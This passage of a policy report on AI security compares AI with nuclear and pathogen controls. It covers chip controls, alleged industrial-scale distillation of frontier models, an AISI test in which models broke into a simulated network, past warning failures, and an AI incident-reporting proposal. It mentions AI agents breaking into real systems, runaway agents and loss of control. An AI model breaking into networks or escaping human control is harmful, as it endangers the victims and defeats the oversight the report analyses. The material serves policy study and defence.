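| Can others detect its use? | Sometimes, through informants, purchases and messages | Outbreaks, yes; secret laboratory work, rarely | Partly on a company's servers; hardly at all on a private computer |
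| Can investigators trace harm to its source? | Usually | Sometimes, after months or years | Often if a company has logs; much less easily with an open-weight model |
| How much legitimate use would controls burden? | Little for explosives, more for surveillance | A small profession that does valuable work | Hundreds of millions of people and most industries |

Physical controls are weakening even in biology. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, using DNA ordered from a supplier. Locking up virus samples can't prevent that, so governments also want suppliers to screen DNA orders.

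The biggest difference between AI and uranium is that AI can be copied. A thief who takes uranium leaves the owner with less, so a stocktake can reveal the theft. A thief can grow a pathogen from a sample so small that nobody notices it is gone, but only if the thief knows how to keep it alive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and because the owner still has the original, they may never notice the theft.

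A government's power over a technology depends partly on who owns it. Governments controlled nearly all nuclear material from the start, and they pay for much of the research on dangerous pathogens, but private companies own the frontier AI models. These companies are easier to regulate because there are only a few of them. However, nobody knows how many people have copies of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face. Licences give little control over how people use open-weight models. For example, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though Meta's terms prohibited it.

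Detecting misuse of a model depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can search users' requests for signs of misuse. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April 2026 that the leading American companies did this with "mixed success" and also had to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use (Toner, 2026). A private computer running a model for a terrorist looks much like one running a video game, whereas nuclear material gives off radiation and an outbreak makes people ill.

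The FBI took nearly seven years to name a suspect in the anthrax letters case, and scientists still argue about the origin of COVID-19. AI incidents can be quicker to trace if a company has good records, as when OpenAI traced the break-in at Hugging Face to its own models five days after Hugging Face announced it. If a criminal had used an open-weight model on rented computers, no AI developer would have had such records, although investigators could still have followed the internet traffic.

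The last row describes the biggest political obstacle. Only a few hundred American organisations have registered to work with select agents, so strict rules inconvenience relatively few people. Businesses, researchers and start-ups increasingly rely on open-weight models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), and the Trump administration supports such models while condemning Chinese copying. An agency that tried to license every download would have to regulate a large part of the software industry.

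### Chips, data centres and secret weights

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue. Some evidence suggests that they are scarce even for a rich state. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Our latest work* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. One data centre is a poor measure of a country's total computing power, but the gap is large, and a terrorist group could not build anything like either one.

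Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. Individual chips are easier to move. Trade data suggest that smugglers took $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The controls still have some effect, since smuggled chips cost more and arrive unpredictably, but they don't cut off a country that can smuggle on that scale.

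Chip controls work mainly against states. They can limit how many frontier models a rival trains and how many copies it runs at once, but not what a small group does with a model it has downloaded.

Unreleased weights are scarce only while the developer keeps them secret. They resemble a sample in a secure laboratory, except that a thief could take them without entering the building. Securing them matters a lot because defenders are least prepared for the newest models. But the benefit fades quickly. If a competitor publishes a model of similar ability six months later, security will have delayed access to that ability by only six months.

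### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a company keeps its model's weights perfectly secure, a rival can copy some of the model's capabilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers the company sells. Uranium doesn't carry this risk, because a power station can sell electricity without giving buyers a way to obtain its fuel.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling frontier AI models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the outputs of others. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say the companies have collected billions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok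 models since at least late 2024. DeepSeek allegedly got models to set out their reasoning step by step, which teaches a new model how to solve problems as well as what the answers are.

The alleged methods resemble those used in money laundering. The companies spread their questions over pools of accounts and bought access through resellers that hide who is asking. When an American company blocked one route, they automatically switched to another, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. MiniMax redirected its questions to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies also say Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model using Claude Fable 5, one of the two models the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw for 18 days in June. A model that officials thought too risky for the public may therefore already have helped to train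 a Chinese one.

The advisory is more convincing about how the campaigns worked than about who was responsible. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them, and as SecureWorld points out, they gave no direct evidence of state direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The agencies described copying as the core of the companies' strategy, but the companies also employ good researchers, and that description doesn't show how far behind they would be without copying.

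American officials also can't ban distillation outright, because developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem".

The agencies asked American developers to improve detection, alter their responses to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with each other, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Detection is the hardest of these because a copier may ask a million questions that are each harmless, and developers can recognize the copying only by looking at them together. A DNA supplier, by contrast, can refuse a single order that matches a dangerous virus. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, compared the task to "looking for needles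 in an enormous haystack" in a report by the Associated Press (2026), though he thought companies could do better if they shared information.

The advice on altering responses also has a drawback. A company would give worse answers to accounts it suspected of copying its model, without telling them. The Next Web objects that every mistake would leave an ordinary customer with poor answers and no way to know. A hospital that suddenly starts using a model heavily could look a lot like someone trying to copy it.

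Controls of this kind may slow copying and make it more expensive, but they seem unlikely to stop it while American companies want to sell their models to as many customers as possible. When the White House first promised to fight distillation in the spring, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the plan would worry China's AI companies much, and the advisory suggests he was right.

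### How far open-weight models trail

The value of most other controls depends on the gap between the best models and the best open-weight ones. Estimates vary:

- Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues.
- CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* put it at about six to eight months in June 2026, without giving a source.
- The Cipher Brief put it at three to seven months the same month, for Chinese models.
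- Mahmood's figure, also from 2026, is three months on average.

The recent figures are lower than most of the 2024 range, so the gap has probably narrowed, but the estimates are imprecise and use different methods. They also describe general ability rather than hacking skill. A model trained on another model's answers may do well on popular tests but worse on long, unfamiliar tasks such as breaking into a network, so the gap in hacking could be wider than the gap in test scores.

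The best open models are usually too large for a home computer, but this offers limited protection because people can rent powerful machines by the hour. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

Özcan and colleagues point out that further training can weaken an open-weight model's safeguards by accident as well as on purpose. They would keep open release, which benefits research and countries without AI companies of their own, but they propose a tiered system in which developers publish weights only after showing that the risks are manageable. This rule is sensible for one company or country, but as they acknowledge, one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The system would therefore need nearly every capable developer to take part, including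 the Chinese ones.

The gap could also widen for commercial or political reasons. Chinese companies publish weights because it serves their interests, and if they stopped, the best open models might fall much further behind. A government shouldn't count on them stopping, but that would do more for containment than any current US measure.

Restricting an AI model can do little to delay the spread of an ability that other models already have. The government acted after an Amazon report on what Fable 5 could do, but according to CyberScoop, older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do the same things. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 in June kept the ability from almost nobody.

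### What a break-in might cost

The AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated network for an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, unlike in an earlier test, the designers had planted no way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still got in on all 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time.

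GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Prices for a given level of AI performance have been falling very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to Zero Energy, the cost after *t* years would be

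cost = $168 ÷ 13^*t*,

or about $13 after one year and $1 after two.

Roodman and Bye found that costs fall about 75-fold a year when an ability is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the faster rate, the attack would cost about $2 after one year. At the slower rate, it would cost $36 after one year and $8 after two. Almost anybody could afford any of these amounts, so the exact rate matters less than it might seem.

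The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them are generous to the attacker:

- **The price trend carries over to hacking.** Roodman and Bye measured mathematics, science questions and games such as chess, and they say their figures are not exact.
- **Safeguards are off.** AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
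- **Nobody is defending the network.** It had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether the model would have been caught.
- **The attacker has a head start.** A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no passwords.
- **The target never improves.** In reality, defenders can use the same models to find and fix the same flaws.

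Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. They also had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what they can do. A real break-in would probably cost more than $168 today, and perhaps far more against an alert security team.

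But $168 is already trivial for a criminal gang. OpenAI's safeguards, rather than the price, keep most criminals from using GPT-6.2 Astra this way, and a further fall in price would mainly change how many targets they could attack. With $10,000, an attacker could pay for about 60 such runs now, 770 in a year and 10,000 the year after. Small clinics and local water companies have been partly protected because they weren't worth a skilled hacker's time, but they would be worth trying to attack at a dollar each.

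The lower price also helps defenders, since a clinic could pay for the same search and find the hole before an attacker does. But the clinic would then have to fix it, and unlike the price of the search, the cost of staff and new equipment isn't falling 13-fold a year.

### Which controls buy time and which last

Restrictions on hosted models, such as filters, identity checks and early access for defenders, keep a new ability from most attackers for only months, until somebody publishes an open-weight model that is about as good. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If open models trail by three to eight months in hacking too, one should match it between February and July 2027. If the 13-fold trend holds, a run like AISI's on that model would cost about $90 in February or $30 in July, and the user could remove any safeguards. Measures against distillation might lengthen the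 delay, but nobody has shown by how much.

Chip controls can last for years, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and a new factory takes years to build. They are worth keeping for their effect on rival states. But they will become less effective each year at keeping any particular AI ability out of reach, as developers learn to get the same performance from less computing power.

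The most durable borrowed controls are probably those on materials that an attacker still needs after getting advice from an AI model. However good models become at biology, someone who wants to make a virus still has to obtain the DNA, so screening DNA orders will remain useful as long as it covers every supplier and keeps up with sequences redesigned by AI. Controls on explosives and toxic chemicals have the same advantage. They also burden far fewer people than controls on AI would.

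Hackers don't need pathogens or weapons materials, so cyber security is the first area where resilience has to replace denial. Accidents also call for resilience, because denial only keeps AI away from the wrong people, and the company whose agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal had every right to run it. Governments can still expect denial to help a good deal against biological weapons, though they would be unwise to rely on it alone.

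In cyber security the change should start before denial fails, because repairs are slow. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace an old computer system, and open-weight models match a new frontier ability eight months after it appears. Even if the hospital orders the replacement on the day the frontier model comes out, it will be exposed for ten months. It could take the old system offline for some of that time, which was the first thing the Five Eyes agencies recommended in June.

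## Do governments act on warnings before a disaster?

Governments often fail to spend money in response to a warning, as a hospital does when it replaces its computers before anyone attacks them. The two best-documented American failures came before the September 2001 attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic. They had different causes, and AI policy could repeat either failure.

### The summer of 2001

The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* reports that the CIA put more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden into the President's Daily Brief between 20 January and 10 September 2001. The brief is a secret report for the president and a handful of senior officials. In late June an advisory warned that "spectacular" attacks were highly likely in the near term. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, recalled that by late July things could not "get any worse".

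The US government reacted, mostly overseas. American troops in six countries went on the highest alert, the Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, and the embassy in Yemen closed. This was reasonable, because most of the specific threats concerned targets abroad.

The government did much less at home. On 5 July Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, met officials from the FBI, the immigration service, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other agencies. Several left believing they could not send warnings to their field offices. A White House official remembered a looser instruction to "do what you can" within the secrecy rules. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could share with field offices but never received one.

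On 6 August 2001, the president's brief included an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned about 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden. President Bush found this heartening, but the CIA had only repeated what the FBI told it, and nobody checked how substantial the investigations were. The National Security Council did not meet to discuss the article. The 9/11 Commission concluded, in a passage reprinted in *The System Was Blinking Red*, that the domestic agencies "did not have direction, and did not have a plan to institute".

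### What the commission blamed

The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Its chairman, Thomas Kean, called the result "above all, a failure of imagination", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Report Assails Failures*.

That phrase can mislead, because several people had imagined something like the attack. In August 1999 FAA analysts described a "suicide hijacking operation", though they thought it unlikely. The year before, Clarke had run an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters, but the pilots would need orders from the president on when to shoot. There was no procedure for getting those orders, and the exercise ended without a clear solution.

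The 9/11 Commission found that the government lacked a routine for turning such ideas into action. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence analysts had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. They worked out how an enemy might strike, listed the signs of each plan, looked for those signs, and prepared defences against the most dangerous plans. The CIA's counterterrorism centre never did this for hijacked aircraft. If it had, the list of signs might have included a suspected terrorist learning to fly large jets. In August 2001 the FBI arrested such a man, Zacarias Moussaoui. CIA leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but nobody connected the case with the warnings of an attack.

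The management failures were more mundane. In January 2000 the CIA was following Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future hijackers, after a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, but it lost them in Bangkok. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist, and on 15 January both men landed in Los Angeles. The NSA could have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own records, but it waited for a request and never received one. Although a senior CIA official later told the commission that everyone involved had been responsible for the case, in practice nobody was managing it.

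Even a clear order from the top had little effect. In December 1998 Tenet wrote to senior intelligence officials that "we are at war." The head of the NSA thought the memo was meant for the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies. Tenet couldn't use funding to enforce the order, because he did not control those agencies' budgets.

Officials also never agreed on how serious the threat was. A week before the September 11 attacks, Clarke complained that some of them regarded al-Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. If they were right, existing policy might have been adequate. A new National Intelligence Estimate could have made officials debate the question openly, but the agencies had not completed one on terrorism since 1997. Officials disagree in much the same way about how serious the threat from AI is.

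Preventing the attacks would have been harder than it looks in hindsight. Clarke told the commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one theory among tens of thousands of threat reports. He also accepted that his own policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if Bush had adopted it at once. The commission doubted that watchlisting the two men would have stopped them, because al-Qaeda replaced operatives who could not enter the country.

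The government had handled one earlier warning well. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 terrorists who were planning bombings, and an American customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border to attack Los Angeles airport. The arrests were widely reported when people were already nervous about computer failures at the new year. The FBI, which normally shared almost nothing, passed information to other agencies, and warnings reached local police and airport managers. Members of the public swamped FBI offices with calls. The commission wrote that "the government relaxed" afterwards.

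### The best-prepared country in the world

The US government publicly warned of a pandemic before COVID-19. Its 2017 and 2018 threat assessments warned that a close relative of the virus that causes COVID-19 had "pandemic potential" if it began to spread efficiently between people (Euronews, 2020). The January 2019 assessment said the country would remain vulnerable to the next flu pandemic or other large outbreak. Two officials told Time that the 2020 draft contained a similar warning, but the hearing planned for 12 February did not take place.

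Officials could not tell from these warnings what to do on a particular day. A warning that the country is vulnerable to a pandemic is true every year, so it gives them no reason to act this year instead of next.

After the West African Ebola epidemic, the Obama administration created a directorate for global health security on the National Security Council staff. In 2018 the Trump administration merged it into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Defenders of the change said the experts were still there and worked better as part of a larger team. Critics replied that the White House no longer had a senior official who worked only on pandemics. Nobody can show how much difference a separate office would have made in January 2020.

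The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first of 195 countries in preparedness for outbreaks. It scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and exposure to risk. Yet in 2020 the United States reported one of the highest numbers of COVID-19 cases per person, as *A Retrospective Global Assessment of Factors Associated With COVID-19 Policies* points out.

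One country's high death toll doesn't discredit an index, so researchers compared scores with deaths across many countries. They used the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. If better-prepared countries lost fewer people, *r* should be clearly negative. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports an *r* of 0.31 for the first half of 2020, which means that countries with higher scores tended slightly to have more deaths. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* notes that Jamaica and Fiji had virtually eliminated the virus by June 2020, though the index had rated them among the least prepared.

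Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom for longer and found that the correlation reversed. Early on, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (*r* = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (*r* = −0.55). One plausible explanation is that the virus reached rich, well-connected countries first, and their laboratories and health systems helped more later on. The sample is small and European, so it can't justify the American ranking, but the reversal is a good reason not to dismiss the index.

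An index of this kind mostly measures the resources a country has, but the first weeks of an outbreak depend heavily on how fast its leaders use them. By late 2026 the United States would probably score well on a similar index for AI, because it has a testing centre, classified benchmarks and a task force. That score would be little help in predicting what officials would do when they first learned of a runaway agent.

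### Neglect, then overreaction

People who work on epidemics often describe a cycle of panic and neglect. After a disaster, governments provide money, create offices and pass laws. Then their attention moves elsewhere, the money runs out, and the offices are weak or gone by the time the next disaster comes. Hoffman sees the same cycle in counterterrorism. He says funding for programmes has dried up and the country risks repeating the complacency of the years before 2001.

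*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes a "deep reluctance" to spend money on protection against threats that may never materialise. This reluctance can be rational for an individual official. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any year. An official who serves for four years has about an 8% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98⁴), so he will probably benefit more from spending the money on something voters notice. But over 50 years, the country has about a 64% chance of suffering the disaster at least once.

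After a disaster the incentives reverse. An official's career is over if he does too little and a second attack follows, while few people will blame him for doing too much. The worst result after 2001 was the invasion of Iraq. Smaller disasters can also lead to rules that don't address the problem. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, the FAA raised the minimum experience for airline co-pilots from 190 hours to 1,500, although both pilots already had more than 1,500 hours.

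Some reforms that follow a shock are excellent. The September 11 attacks led to stronger cockpit doors, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led the nuclear regulator to station its own inspectors at every plant. But both reforms were possible earlier, and a government that considers its options before a disaster has more time to reject the bad ones.

### Can a demonstration replace a disaster?

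In spring 2026, Anthropic showed how well its Mythos model could find software flaws. About two months later, Trump signed two directives on AI and security, an encouraging case of a government acting before anyone had died. Bush also acted early with his 2005 bird flu plan, when the virus had killed people in Asia but had not caused an outbreak among Americans. By comparison, a July 1995 intelligence estimate broadly predicted the September 11 attacks more than six years before they happened.

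Mythos probably worked as a warning for the same reasons Ressam's arrest did. It was specific and public, officials did not have to trust a forecast, and cyber agencies already knew how to respond. The agent break-ins disclosed that summer had a similar effect. The White House accord and the new task force followed in the autumn.

The response has been quick but has consisted mostly of requests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, a House subcommittee asked the company for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies signed a letter warning that AI might advance beyond "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". In January 2000, Washington's interest did not outlast the news coverage, and it is too early to know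 whether it will this time.

Hacking is also unusually easy to demonstrate. A company can let a model attack a test network and show officials the results. Nobody can safely stage a pandemic or an irreversible loss of control, so officials may not see a convincing demonstration of the worst dangers in time.

Several practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey wrote that the government had no framework, threshold or process for acting on a sign that people were losing control of an AI system. One expected that "there will be signals" but doubted that officials would be ready. When asked to choose the biggest gaps in defences against AI threats, 48% of respondents picked legal and regulatory frameworks and 38% picked coordination between government and companies. The written answers were optional, so they don't show how many of the 111 respondents shared the worry, and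 the survey closed before the task force existed.

The claim that there is "no mechanism" is also slightly too strong. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act among the legal frameworks that address loss of control. The California law requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but those reports do not oblige the federal government to act.

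### A proposal for a national incident regime

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a federal mechanism with three phases. Alejandro Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

1. **Preparation.** Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in that argument.
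2. **Rapid response.** The developer tells a government agency about an incident at once, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. If necessary, the agency coordinates the effort to contain the harm.
3. **Hardening defences.** The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and the developer's records. It can then order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

In Ortega's example, a developer that has claimed its safeguards are robust finds that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity company. The claim now looks weaker, so the developer phones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the electricity company and passes the attacker's details to the police. About three weeks later, it begins an investigation, finds the trick that defeated the safeguards, and requires all developers to test for it.

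Ortega borrowed each part from industries where an accident could kill thousands. American nuclear plants must report events within 1 to 24 hours, depending on their severity, even when nobody is hurt. In 2024 one plant reported that a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. Airlines must report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the cause, and the FAA can then change the rules.

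The definition of an incident is the cleverest part of Ortega's proposal, because the developer does much of the thinking in advance and near misses count. It is also the easiest part to exploit, since a company that makes fewer claims will have fewer incidents to report. Ortega admits this and suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require certain broad claims. He doesn't say how strong the evidence must be before a claim counts as weakened. If a company says its safeguards are robust, it might have to report every user who gets around them, and the agency could receive more reports than it can handle, as Clarke did.

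The events of 2026 made other gaps in Ortega's proposal more important. It covers only models in public use, but most of that year's known break-ins happened during tests. It does not settle who would report an incident involving an open-weight model, or whether the agency would have enough skilled staff to investigate one. It also gives the agency the power both to investigate incidents and to order changes. Aviation separates these jobs, which leaves investigators free to criticise the rules.

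OpenAI took 54 days to log the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell the Australian agency. A similar 24-hour deadline for notifying the victim could have cut the 29 days to one. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the 24 hours begin when the company discovers the incident, and Ortega does not say how hard a company must look for incidents.

### What turns a warning into action

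One person or office has to be responsible for acting on a warning. The Mihdhar case failed because each office thought another was handling it, and much the same happened inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The Super Intelligence Force now has that responsibility for AI in the federal government. But its leader could, like Tenet, be unable to get the agencies he coordinates to act if they keep their own budgets and priorities.

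The owner needs an agreed trigger to know when to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, grades loss of control by severity. At level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and "corrective measures" no longer work. A trigger at that level would come too late, so useful triggers would have to be set at lower levels.

Lower triggers will produce false alarms. Suppose that one suspicious event in 1,000 is a real loss of control, and that a monitoring system catches 90% of the real ones but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 events it will flag 90 real cases and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 56 will be real. The first response therefore has to cause little disruption, such as pausing one system for a few hours while somebody looks at the logs. Agreeing on it beforehand also makes officials less likely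 to overreact, because they will already have a proportionate step to take.

Legal authority determines how fast governments can act. In Clarke's 1998 exercise, fighters were available but nobody had a procedure for authorising them to fire. On September 11, the FAA had the power to close American airspace and did so within an hour of the first crash. At the survey's launch, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute suggested working out what the president can already do about AI under existing law, because Congress is slow (Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). That would be an easy place to start, though a company might challenge an order based on a law written for another purpose.

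The last requirement is funding that doesn't depend on a recent scare. Generous and colleagues want the government to prepare dedicated teams and set aside resources in case a malicious AI escapes human control. They wrote the paper at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory with an interest in getting some of this work. Their reasoning is still sound, because a team formed after an agent has escaped will spend its first days finding office space and getting security clearances.

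Preparation doesn't force a leader to act. In January 2020 the United States had a pandemic strategy, emergency laws, a stockpile and the top score in the Global Health Security Index, and it still lost valuable weeks in responding to COVID-19. But a plan that specifies in advance when to act can make inaction harder to hide. If an AI company's plan says that testing stops when an agent reaches an outside system, someone has to order the testing to continue, and investigators can later ask who gave that order.
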